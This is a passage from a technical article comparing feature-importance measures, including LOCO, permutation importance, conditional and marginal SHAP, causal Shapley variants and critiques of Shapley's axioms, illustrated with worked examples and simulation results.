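Verdinelli and Wasserman propose three axioms of their own:

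- Functional dependence: a feature scores zero if, and only if, the best prediction $\mu(x)$ doesn't depend on it.
- Correlation-free: the score doesn't depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient, $\beta_j^2$.

Neither LOCO nor the Shapley value is correlation-free, and the Shapley value also violates functional dependence, as the score of 1.62 for $X_2$ shows. To satisfy all three axioms, they use decorrelated LOCO, an idea from their earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021). It is the LOCO score that a feature would have if it were independent of the others and the outcome still depended on the features in the same way. For a feature $W$ and the remaining features $Z$, the formula is

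$$\text{dLOCO}(W) = \frac{\iint \big(\mu(w,z) - \mu_0(z)\big)^2\,p(w)\,p(z)\,dw\,dz}{\text{Var}(W)}, \qquad \mu_0(z) = \int \mu(w,z)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

Here $\mu_0(z)$ is the prediction averaged over the marginal distribution of $W$. In the two-feature example, let $W$ be $X_1$, so $\mu(w,z) = 2w + z$. If $X_1$ has mean zero, $\mu_0(z) = z$ and the two predictions differ by $2w$. The average square of this difference is 4, and dividing by the variance of 1 gives 4, whatever the correlation between the features. The same steps give 1 for $X_2$.

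Correcting for correlation, which Verdinelli and Wasserman call "a Faustian bargain", brings back the problem of impossible cases. The product $p(w)\,p(z)$ gives weight to combinations that rarely or never occur, so the model has to extrapolate, as it does after shuffling. In one of the 2023 simulations, the outcome was $5W$ plus noise, and another feature was close to $3W^2$. Most combinations of the two features never occurred, and the decorrelated LOCO estimate was too low.

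They therefore recommend a smaller change, which divides LOCO by the variance of the part of the feature that the others can't predict:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(X_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}.$$

In the example this is $0.76/0.19 = 4$ for $X_1$ and $0.19/0.19 = 1$ for $X_2$, and computing it requires no extrapolation. Correlation can still distort the score in nonlinear models, and when two features are exact copies, the formula gives zero divided by zero.

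Normalising LOCO also has drawbacks. The score is no longer a rise in loss and, unlike the ordinary LOCO score, it depends on the feature's units. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its score by a million, so the features need a common scale before their scores are compared.

The normalised score can also be difficult to estimate. When Verdinelli and Wasserman used standard random forests on a linear problem with 21 correlated features, their estimates were too low, and the error grew with the correlation. They got better results by fitting a linear regression first and training a forest on its residuals.

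### What refitting changes

LOCO trains a new model without the feature, so its score describes the information in the data more than it describes the existing model. A lender's model might rely heavily on savings, while a model trained without savings could predict almost as well from income. Savings would then have a LOCO score near zero, even if the existing model rejected applicants because their savings were low.

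In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) call these two kinds of importance "predictive sensitivity" and "model necessity". For linear regression with equally correlated features, they found that permutation importance follows the formula given earlier, while the square root of LOCO is proportional to the t-statistic, the coefficient divided by its standard error. A feature correlated with others can have a large coefficient but a small t-statistic, because the data contain little evidence about its separate effect.

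De Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, go further and argue that only refitting is guaranteed to identify the features that are part of the process that generated the data. A model could use an unnecessary feature and still predict as well as possible. Replacing that feature's values would worsen its predictions, but a model trained without the feature would predict just as well.

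Under squared error, however, any two models that reach the lowest possible loss must make the same predictions wherever there are data. An ideal model can therefore rely on an unnecessary feature only where there are no data, and conditional replacement never produces inputs there. The argument is valid against marginal replacement and against imperfect models, which include nearly all models in practice.

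LOCO scores can also be inaccurate when the model is imperfect. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen compared six learning methods on simulated data with known true LOCO scores. On outcomes that depended only on interactions, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores averaged 0.65 to 0.71 for boosted trees and 0.73 to 0.75 for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and take a new dataset as context. "Refitting" these models only means deleting a column from the context.

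### A comparison on principle

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) judge measures by what they call the minimal axiom, which requires that a feature score zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome once all the other features are known. They also want researchers to define the quantity of interest before choosing how to estimate it, and then to provide statistical guarantees for the features they select.

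LOCO satisfies the axiom. Under standard assumptions about the noise, permutation importance and SAGE with marginal replacement do too. SAGE with conditional replacement, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues treat as the standard Shapley value, does not satisfy it, and neither does scoring each feature by how well it predicts alone. In their example for the Shapley value, two features have a correlation of 0.6 and the outcome depends on only one of them, but the irrelevant feature's theoretical share of the credit is 18%.

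The result for permutation importance contradicts Ewald and colleagues, who had argued that this measure can't test whether a feature adds information beyond the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reason that the best possible model doesn't use a feature that adds no such information, so shuffling that feature has no effect. This holds for a trained model only if its reliance on the feature disappears as the training data grow.

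They also show that LOCO's target can be estimated without refitting the model. Under squared error, the target is exactly half the rise in loss when a feature's values are replaced with draws from its conditional distribution given the other features. In the two-feature example, replacing $X_1$ in this way raises the loss by 1.52, so the target is 0.76. On bike-rental data, methods that estimate this quantity gave similar scores, but those that refitted the model varied more from run to run.

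In simulations with ten correlated features and 5,000 samples, only the measures that fail the axiom gave credit to an irrelevant feature. The same measures gave credit to the year in the bike data, a feature that Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider unimportant. This second result is weaker evidence, because the data may include the number of days since records began, as Ewald and colleagues' version does. That number determines the year exactly, so with it in the data the year would add nothing even if rentals had grown strongly from one year to the next.

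Reyero Lobo and colleagues favour LOCO over standard Shapley values in their comparison, but they don't support Verdinelli and Wasserman's correlation-free axiom as a general rule. For example, a house's floor area and number of rooms carry overlapping information, and someone interested in their unique contributions would want the scores to reflect that overlap. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), which Wasserman co-wrote, presents a newer method that converts the features into independent ones before scoring them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues find that this method can inflate the importance of irrelevant features.

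The minimal axiom reflects a choice to define importance as what LOCO measures, the information that no other feature supplies. A rule designed to share overlapping information was therefore bound to fail to satisfy it. The comparison also assumes that no feature is an exact function of the others, which leaves out the case where LOCO is most misleading.

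## What should stand in for a missing feature

Suppose feature 1 is 0 for half of the samples in a large dataset and 1 for the other half, and that feature 2 and the outcome both always equal feature 1. A model predicts the outcome perfectly by returning feature 1 and ignoring feature 2.

Shuffling feature 1 gives half of the samples the wrong value. Each of these has a squared error of 1, so the permutation importance of feature 1 is 0.5. Shuffling feature 2 changes no prediction, so its importance is zero.

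Conditional permutation shuffles a feature only among samples that have the same values of the other features. Samples that share a value of feature 2 also share a value of feature 1, so the shuffle changes nothing and both features score zero. LOCO also scores both at zero, because a model refitted without one column can use the other.

Consider a sample in which both features are 1. Its prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the two SHAP values must sum to 0.5. If feature 1 is known, the prediction is 1 whatever replaces feature 2. If only feature 2 is known, the result depends on the replacement method. Marginal replacement draws feature 1 from the whole dataset, so the expected prediction stays at 0.5. Feature 2 contributes nothing, and feature 1 gets the full 0.5. Conditional replacement draws feature 1 only from samples where feature 2 is 1. Feature 1 is always 1 in those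 samples, so the expected prediction rises to 1. Whichever feature is added first then contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.25 when averaged over the two orders.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation | 0 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value, marginal replacement | 0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP value, conditional replacement | 0.25 | 0.25 |

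The first three rows show rises in average loss, and the last two show shares of one prediction, so only the pattern within each row matters. SAGE follows the same pattern as SHAP. Covert and colleagues show that with conditional replacement, two features that determine each other always get equal SAGE values.

### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this pair of features to argue that conditional replacement is a mistake, because it gives feature 2 credit even though changing that feature cannot change the model's output. This doesn't violate the null-player axiom, which applies to the game, because feature 2 does change the value of a coalition in the conditional game. Janzing and colleagues care instead about whether the model depends on the feature.

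They base their alternative on causal inference. They distinguish a person's real features, such as her actual income, from the numbers that somebody enters into the model. Real features may influence one another in complicated ways, but inside the computer the inputs simply cause the output. To measure the effect of some inputs, an analyst can set them to chosen values $x_S$ and leave the rest alone. In Judea Pearl's notation, where "do" means setting a variable rather than observing it,

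$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})\big].$$

The right-hand side is the value function with marginal replacement. The missing features keep their dependence on one another and lose only their dependence on the features the analyst has set. This requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation. If Janzing and colleagues are right, marginal replacement is the better definition, and bringing the approximation closer to conditional replacement makes SHAP worse. Both versions remain in use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use marginal replacement by default, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes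 conditional replacement as the standard. An analyst can easily read about conditional replacement and then use software that applies marginal replacement.

In 2020 Chen and colleagues compared marginal and conditional SHAP values on the LendingClub data. They fitted a logistic regression, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set up to ten of them to their averages, starting from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal SHAP value is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature is set to its average. The test also changed only the model's inputs, whereas an applicant who really raised her income might change several other features at the same time.

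### The case for conditional replacement

The main objection to marginal replacement is that it creates impossible inputs. In a census example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), a person who has never married can receive the value "husband" for another feature.

In *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008), Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues argued that shuffling also tests the wrong hypothesis. Shuffling a feature makes it independent of both the outcome and the other features, so the loss can rise because the feature helped to predict the outcome or merely because it depended on the other features. (A feature that the model ignores gets zero importance even if it is correlated with others, but random forests tend to use features that are correlated with influential ones.) In an example they cite, hospitals that treat sicker patients have higher rates of both complications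 after surgery and death, but the two rates are unrelated among hospitals with equally sick patients. Shuffling complication rates only among hospitals with equally sick patients would show that these rates add nothing to a prediction of mortality.

To apply this to random forests, Strobl and colleagues divided the samples into cells at the points where each tree splits the other features, then shuffled the feature within each cell. They conditioned only on features whose correlation with the shuffled one was at least 0.2.

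Strobl and colleagues tested conditional permutation on 12 simulated features, the first four of which had pairwise correlations of 0.9. Features 1 and 2 had coefficients of 5, and the uncorrelated features 5 and 6 had coefficients of −5. Ordinary shuffling greatly overstated the importance of the correlated features. Conditional permutation gave features 1, 2, 5 and 6 about the same importance, which the researchers counted as a success.

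Exact conditional replacement would not have given that result. Only 13% of feature 1's variance remains once the other three correlated features are known, so its score in the true linear function should be about 13% of feature 5's. The cells were apparently too coarse to remove most of the dependence. In a later simulation with larger trees, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* found that conditional permutation could favour the uncorrelated features instead. Larger trees produce smaller cells, which may explain the reversal.

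Some versions fall between ordinary and conditional permutation importance. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, treat the correlation threshold as a setting that moves the score towards one or the other. *xplainfi* describes a general family in which the analyst chooses which features to hold fixed. Fixing none of them gives ordinary permutation importance, and fixing all the others gives the conditional kind. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, says that giving credit to a merely correlated feature "is not outright wrong", since importance has several meanings, but warns that this will surprise people used to regression coefficients.

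Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that marginal scores can differ between models that make the same prediction for every sample that can occur. In the duplicated-feature example, $x_2$, $\frac{1}{2}x_1 + \frac{1}{2}x_2$ and $11x_1 - 10x_2$ are three such models. With conditional replacement, each feature's SHAP value is 0.25 in all three. With marginal replacement, the last model's SHAP values are 5.5 for $x_1$ and −5 for $x_2$, although its prediction is only 0.5 above average.

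Marginal replacement can hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The global Shapley value for sex fell to zero under marginal replacement but stayed similar under conditional replacement. An auditor who relied on the marginal value would think the problem had gone, although the decisions had hardly changed.

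Conditional scores have the opposite weakness. If a model uses only occupation, they will still give some credit to sex whenever the two are correlated, so they can't show whether the model uses sex itself. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP values to detect indirect dependence on a sensitive feature, but they note that a simple correlation check could find it too.

Frye and colleagues also built a test with a known answer. They generated 10,000 samples with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the samples, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model identified these outliers perfectly, and the correct explanation of an outlier is its first five features. Marginal SHAP values failed to rank those five highest for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and two thirds at higher noise. Conditional SHAP values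 failed far less often. Marginal replacement failed because mixing features from two ordinary samples often creates an outlier. The experiment gave conditional replacement ideal conditions, since Frye and colleagues knew the distributions and could sample from them directly.

Conditional replacement also comes close to describing the data. Frye and colleagues predicted LSD use from ten features that recorded the use of other drugs, training a separate random forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions of those features. Shapley values based on the accuracy of these forests agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten features.

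That can be the more useful property for a biologist. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted LASSO, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP values found more of those 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP values. However, marginal SHAP values did about as well when they replaced LASSO with elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the main step of the conditional calculation took six hours.

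### Why flexible models extrapolate badly

An impossible input does no harm if the model handles it sensibly. Hooker and Mentch tested when models do, using ten features between 0 and 1 and the outcome

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

They trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 samples, repeated the simulation 50 times, and ranked the features by permutation importance. When the features were independent, the three kinds of model agreed on the order. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above features 3, 4 and 5, which have the same coefficient, and often above feature 9, which has a larger one. Linear models ranked the features in the same order as before.

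The explanation for trees is easiest to see with two features. Suppose the outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise, $x_2$ has no effect, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The training samples lie near the diagonal of a square, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are about equal. Shuffling $x_2$ spreads the samples over the whole square, including the corner with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$, where there is almost no training data.

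A tree still has to make a prediction in that corner. Each leaf covers a rectangle and predicts the average outcome of the training samples inside it, so a leaf that reaches into the empty corner must also extend to samples along the diagonal. If the tree has split on $x_1$, those samples have a high $x_1$, and the prediction is about right. If it has split on $x_2$, both features are low in those samples, and the prediction is too low. Trees often split on $x_2$ because, along the diagonal, it separates high outcomes from low ones almost as well as $x_1$ does.

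For a sample with both features at 0.9, changing $x_2$ to 0.1 therefore leaves some trees' predictions near 0.9 and moves others towards 0.1. The forest's average prediction falls and its loss rises, so $x_2$ appears to matter. When both features do affect the outcome, as in the ten-feature simulation, the trees also split on them more often because of their combined signal, and this raises both scores further.

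Neural networks extrapolate less predictably. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, which disagreed much more in the empty corners than along the diagonal. These fluctuations in their predictions also increase the loss after shuffling. More data helps somewhat. In a version of the ten-feature simulation where the correlated pair had coefficients of 0.8, the overrating disappeared in large samples when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong, as the sample grew from 100 to 5,000.

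Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that keep the model close to real data, such as conditional permutation, LOCO, or shuffling a feature and then retraining the model on the shuffled data. In their random forest for hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but low after retraining. An analyst who used the first ranking to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which ranked higher after retraining.

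### Two right answers to the same test

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation and calculated what they considered the correct scores from the true function:

| Features | Coefficient | Correct score, no correlation | Correct score, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.176 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.044 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.395 |

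The correlated pair falls below feature 7, which has half the coefficient. (The scores of the independent features should not change with the correlation. They are about 5% higher in the last column, presumably because of estimation error, which is too small to affect the order.)

Hooker and Mentch instead base the correct ranking on the coefficients, so the correlated pair ties with features 3, 4 and 5 whatever the correlation. Shuffling either of the correlated features in a linear model gives it a score of about 0.167. That score is right by Hooker and Mentch's standard but five times too high by Borgonovo and colleagues' standard, even though the linear model extrapolates almost perfectly.

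They also partly disagree about how the models behave. In Borgonovo and colleagues' version, only the random forest gave the pair higher scores than in the independent case. The neural network's scores stayed about the same, perhaps because it explained 99% of the variance, compared with 85% for the forest.

The lower scores are twice each feature's total index, the variance left once all the other features are fixed. Suppose the model is a perfect predictor $g$ and an analyst replaces feature $j$ with a draw $X'_j$ from its conditional distribution. The loss was zero before, so the importance under squared error is

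$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(X_j, X_{-j}) - g(X'_j, X_{-j}))^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}(g(X) \mid X_{-j})\big].$$

The factor of two arises, as it did for linear models, because the two predictions are independent draws from the same distribution once the other features are fixed. For a linear function, the importance is then $2\beta_j^2$ times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. At a correlation of 0.9, that part is roughly a fifth of the full variance, so the score drops from 0.167 to 0.033. Borgonovo and colleagues show that with unrestricted shuffling, the importance is instead twice Verdinelli and Wasserman's decorrelated LOCO before it is divided by the feature's variance.

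Hooker and Mentch use a linear model's coefficients to show that shuffling goes wrong, but the scores from the replacements they recommend don't follow the coefficients either. They prove that for linear models, conditional permutation and the methods that retrain all shrink the scores of correlated features, which they call the compensation effect. They suggest correcting for it with the same division as in Verdinelli and Wasserman's normalised LOCO. This correction is exact only for linear models.

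Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider the shrinkage as serious a problem as extrapolation. As the correlation between two influential features approaches 1, both conditional scores approach zero, and a third feature with a tiny coefficient can outrank them. Conditional Shapley values have a different problem. Suppose a linear model uses $x_1$ with coefficient $\beta$ and doesn't use $x_2$, both features are normally distributed with variance 1, and their correlation is $\rho$. The averages of the squared SHAP values are then

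$$\Big(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\rho^2\Big)\beta^2 \ \text{ for } x_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{4}\rho^2\beta^2 \ \text{ for } x_2.$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the unused feature gets about half as much as the one the model uses.

Zhu and Apley's own method divides a feature's range into short intervals. It moves each sample's value only between the ends of its own interval, records how the prediction changes, and adds up these changes along paths through the data. The score is the variance of the accumulated changes. In a linear model this is $\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j)$, so the ranking follows the coefficients without moving samples far from the data. The method doesn't solve the problem of exact copies, because changing one copy even slightly without the other creates a point outside the data. If a model computes $11x_1 - 10x_2$, both features would still get very large scores.

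An analyst who scores the pair together doesn't have to choose between 0.167 and 0.033. The two features are independent of the other eight, so marginal and conditional replacement are the same for the pair, and both give about 0.63. That is well above the 0.375 for feature 10, the highest-scoring single feature. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable check they know is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model.

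### Shuffling without leaving the data

Conditional replacement requires an estimate of each feature's distribution given the others. Fisher and colleagues proposed doing this by predicting the feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. *Disentangled Feature Importance* notes that this method requires the errors to be independent of the other features, as they are when all the features are jointly normal. The method can also produce impossible values. If a feature must lie between 0 and 1 and its predicted value is 0.98, adding an error of 0.1 gives 1.08.

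Borgonovo and colleagues avoid such values by transforming the features first:

1. Convert every feature to a normal distribution by matching quantiles, so that the median becomes 0 and the value at the 97.5th percentile becomes 1.96.
2. Predict the transformed feature $j$ from the other transformed features.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the samples and add them back to the predictions.
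4. Convert the results back to the original scale, again by matching quantiles.
5. Run the model on the new values and measure the rise in loss.

The new values always stay within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that they also have the right conditional distribution if the features are jointly normal after the first step. In the ten-feature simulation, this method brought the scores of the linear model and the neural network close to the theoretical values, while those of the random forest varied more. But Hooker and Mentch had generated the correlated pair the way the proof assumes, so the simulation doesn't show how well the method works when the assumption fails.

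A harder test used Boston house-price data with 506 samples and 13 features. The most accurate of the three models was a linear regression with products of pairs of features. Under ordinary shuffling, its most important feature was the share of land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. The variance of house values is only 84, so shuffling that feature made the model far worse than predicting the average value for every house. With the restricted shuffle, its score fell to 0.72, and the score for the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65.

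The SHAP values of this regression were just as extreme. One house was worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars) and the model predicted 6.0, but the SHAP value of its property-tax rate was 448. The calculation included artificial versions of the house with predictions as low as −1,000. Another feature, access to highways, had SHAP values down to about −400. Marginal replacement produces large scores with opposite signs for a model like $11x_1 - 10x_2$, whose terms nearly cancel on real data.

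The random forest's scores hardly changed when Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffle. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict −1,000 for a house, whereas products of features can grow without limit. The neural network kept the same leading features, although ordinary shuffling gave one of them a score about four times as high as restricted shuffling did. The damage from extrapolation therefore depends on the model. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation the random forest went wrong and the linear model didn't, while the reverse happened on the housing data.

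The housing results also show how uncertain conditional scores can be. Borgonovo and colleagues tried a second restricted method, based on knockoffs, which are artificial features that imitate the dependence among the real ones. It reduced the zoning score only to 54, 75 times the first method's 0.72. The true function for real houses is unknown, so nobody can say which score is more accurate.

### Following causes in the world

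Neither marginal nor conditional replacement accounts for which features cause which. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Suppose only education is known. Marginal replacement draws seniority from the whole workforce, even though a degree helps people reach senior posts. Conditional replacement adjusts seniority to fit the person's education, but it also adjusts age, which a degree can't change.

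The do-Shapley value uses a different value function:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

Here "do" means changing the real features, which also changes everything they cause. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for changing only the numbers entered into a model. Both groups therefore describe their values as the results of interventions, although the interventions differ.

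In the duplicated-feature example, the do-Shapley value depends on why the features are equal. If feature 1 causes feature 2, or something else causes both, then setting feature 2 doesn't affect feature 1, and feature 1 gets all the credit, as with marginal replacement. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 changes the prediction, and each feature gets 0.25, as with conditional replacement.

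Other causal versions divide the credit differently. *Asymmetric Shapley values* averages only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If feature 2 causes feature 1, feature 2 always joins first and gets all the credit, even though the model doesn't use it. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and separates each feature's effect into a direct part and an indirect part. In the salary example, the indirect part would include what education contributes through seniority.

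All these methods require causal knowledge that the data alone rarely provide. The do-Shapley value needs a full diagram of which variables affect which, and Parafita and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to mistakes in it. Until recently, it also needed a separate formula for each coalition. Parafita and colleagues replace these formulas with a single model of how the data arise, which they can use to simulate any intervention that the diagram allows them to identify. They also skip coalitions whose values must equal one already computed. On simulated data, skipping them made the calculation about ten times as fast as evaluating every coalition. Skipping saves no time if every feature affects the outcome directly.

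### Choosing a replacement for a given use

The right replacement depends on what it means for the feature to be missing. Suppose a temperature sensor fails and sends random readings from its own history. Ordinary shuffling imitates this failure exactly, so the rise in loss measures the damage. The score should include the impossible combinations because the model would receive them. Shuffling also suits a programmer who wants to know how the model's code responds to one input. Sarpong and Commey recommend marginal replacement for this kind of debugging and conditional replacement for measuring predictive importance under the observed data.

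If a clinic stops doing a blood test but keeps its model, it has to fill in the missing result from the patient's other tests, and conditional replacement estimates the effect of doing so. If the clinic also retrains the model without the test, LOCO measures the effect directly. To learn how more education would change employees' salaries, a manager needs a causal diagram or, better, an experiment.

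With marginal replacement, the analyst can then check whether the score is reliable by looking at the model's predictions on the altered samples. Borgonovo and colleagues plot these next to the ordinary predictions, which makes a house value of −1,000 easy to spot. *TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test for scores that extrapolation has inflated. It also treats a large gap between ordinary and conditional permutation importance as a sign of inflation, but this is weaker evidence, because a linear model that extrapolates correctly still shows a fivefold gap in the ten-feature simulation.

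The weak point of conditional replacement is the estimated distribution of the missing features. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that two leading R packages provide no confidence intervals with proven coverage for conditional Shapley importance. Until such intervals are common, an analyst can at least estimate the distribution in two different ways and compare the scores. If they differ as much as 0.72 and 54, neither is a sound basis for deciding whether to keep the feature.

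## Whether Shapley's axioms make a good measure of importance

Suppose two features together raise a prediction 50 points above the average. In one model, each feature adds 25 points whether or not the other is known. In another, neither feature adds anything alone, but together they add 50. The Shapley value of each feature is 25 in both models. Symmetry makes the two shares equal and efficiency makes them sum to 50, so any rule that satisfies those two axioms gives these same values.

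But if feature 1 becomes unknown, the expected prediction falls by 25 points in the first model and by all 50 in the second. Somebody who sees only the two scores of 25 can't tell which will happen.

Shapley's theorem proves that only one rule satisfies his axioms, but not that the resulting scores keep the information a user needs. A game with $d$ features has $2^d$ coalition values, and an attribution reduces them to $d$ scores, so with ten features, 1,024 values become 10 scores. Permutation importance and LOCO also lose information, because they too give one score per feature.

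### Objections to each axiom

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) argues that the axioms suit games better than models. One of its examples concerns copied features, which the earlier game can illustrate. Two players earned 10 and 20 alone and 50 together. If we call them features A and B, their Shapley values are 20 and 30. Suppose we add feature C, an exact copy of B, and use conditional replacement, so that knowing C is as good as knowing B. The scores become 23.3 for A and 13.3 each for B and C.

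The predictions haven't changed, but B's score has fallen by more than half, and B and C together get 26.7 instead of 30. Symmetry requires the copies to have equal scores, and efficiency keeps the total fixed, so A gains what B and C lose. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a perfect proxy for it, fairness audits of the same function would report different numbers depending on whether they counted C. Treating B and C as a single player restores the original scores, but the axioms don't specify which features to combine.

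Despite the null-player axiom, conditional replacement can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Marginal replacement avoids this, but it creates impossible inputs that people can exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who built a model that discriminates on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP creates, so its SHAP values make it look fair.

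Kumar and colleagues mainly criticize additivity, which they, like Serrano, regard as mostly a mathematical convenience. That is too strong for some models, since the prediction of a set of boosted trees is a sum of the trees' predictions. They do concede that additivity is useful in linear models. Without it, a rule could give equal shares to all features that aren't null players, however different their coefficients.

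Critics reply that Shapley values are just as uninformative for products. Suppose a model multiplies its features, which are independent and have a mean of zero. If even one feature is unknown, the expected prediction is zero, so only the full coalition has a nonzero value and every feature gets an equal share. For a sample with values 1, 2 and 10, the prediction is 20 and each feature gets 6.67.

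Equal shares are defensible here if the user thinks in percentages, because the prediction is a product and a 10% increase in any feature raises it by 10%. They mislead a user who thinks in units, because adding 1 to the first feature doubles the prediction, while adding 1 to the third raises it by only 10%.

### What people want from an explanation

Kumar and colleagues also consider whether Shapley values serve three purposes of an explanation: understanding a decision, changing it, and judging whether the model is acceptable.

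Research on how people explain events finds that they usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. SHAP values explain why a prediction differs from the average prediction, but there may be no real case with that average prediction. In the two-feature lending example, the average predicted probability of default was 0.25, but each applicant's was 0.1, 0.2 or 0.6.

People also prefer some causes to others. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people cite the temperature, since neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues consider this at odds with dividing credit among all three causes. The conflict is milder than they suggest. If a cause left out of a coalition counts as absent, Shapley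 values give the temperature 2/3 of the credit and each mutation 1/6, as in the game with one left glove and two right gloves.

Their example about changing a decision is more damaging. A model with one feature computes $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average prediction is 0. A person with $x = 1$ has a prediction of 2, so the Shapley value of $x$ is also 2. She might conclude that raising $x$ would raise her prediction, but it is already at its maximum, and any change in $x$ would lower it.

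A 2020 study of data scientists who used the SHAP software found that many misunderstood what the values represented but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. A 2019 experiment found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compare Shapley values with logical explanations. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the sample's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature from the set would end that guarantee. Huang and Marques-Silva call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

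Their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), includes a function of four features, each 0 or 1. The function returns 1 if feature 4 is 1 and exactly one of the first three features is 0, and returns 0 otherwise. When all four features are 1, the output is 0. Knowing that the first three features are 1 guarantees this output, and no other minimal set of features does, so feature 4 is irrelevant.

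Suppose all 16 possible inputs are equally likely. The contribution of feature 4 depends on how many of the others are known:

| How many of features 1–3 are known | Expected output without feature 4 | Expected output with feature 4 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value gives each row the same weight, so feature 4 scores 0.17 and the three relevant features score −0.12 each. Feature 4 therefore ranks first by magnitude, even though it is irrelevant.

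Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features that is four or more. They also give a lower bound on how many functions rank some irrelevant feature above a relevant one. With ten features, the bound is about $2^{247}$ of the $2^{1024}$ possible functions. They call their bounds loose, so the true number may be far higher. The proof does not show how often the problem affects trained models.

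Their definition of relevance is also strict: a feature is either relevant or irrelevant, and every combination of inputs is treated as possible. Feature 4 is irrelevant because the other three determine the output. But somebody who knows only that feature 4 is 1 should expect an output of 0.375 instead of 0.1875, and the Shapley value averages effects of this kind. For the same reason, the high-income applicant with many accounts had a positive SHAP value for her accounts.

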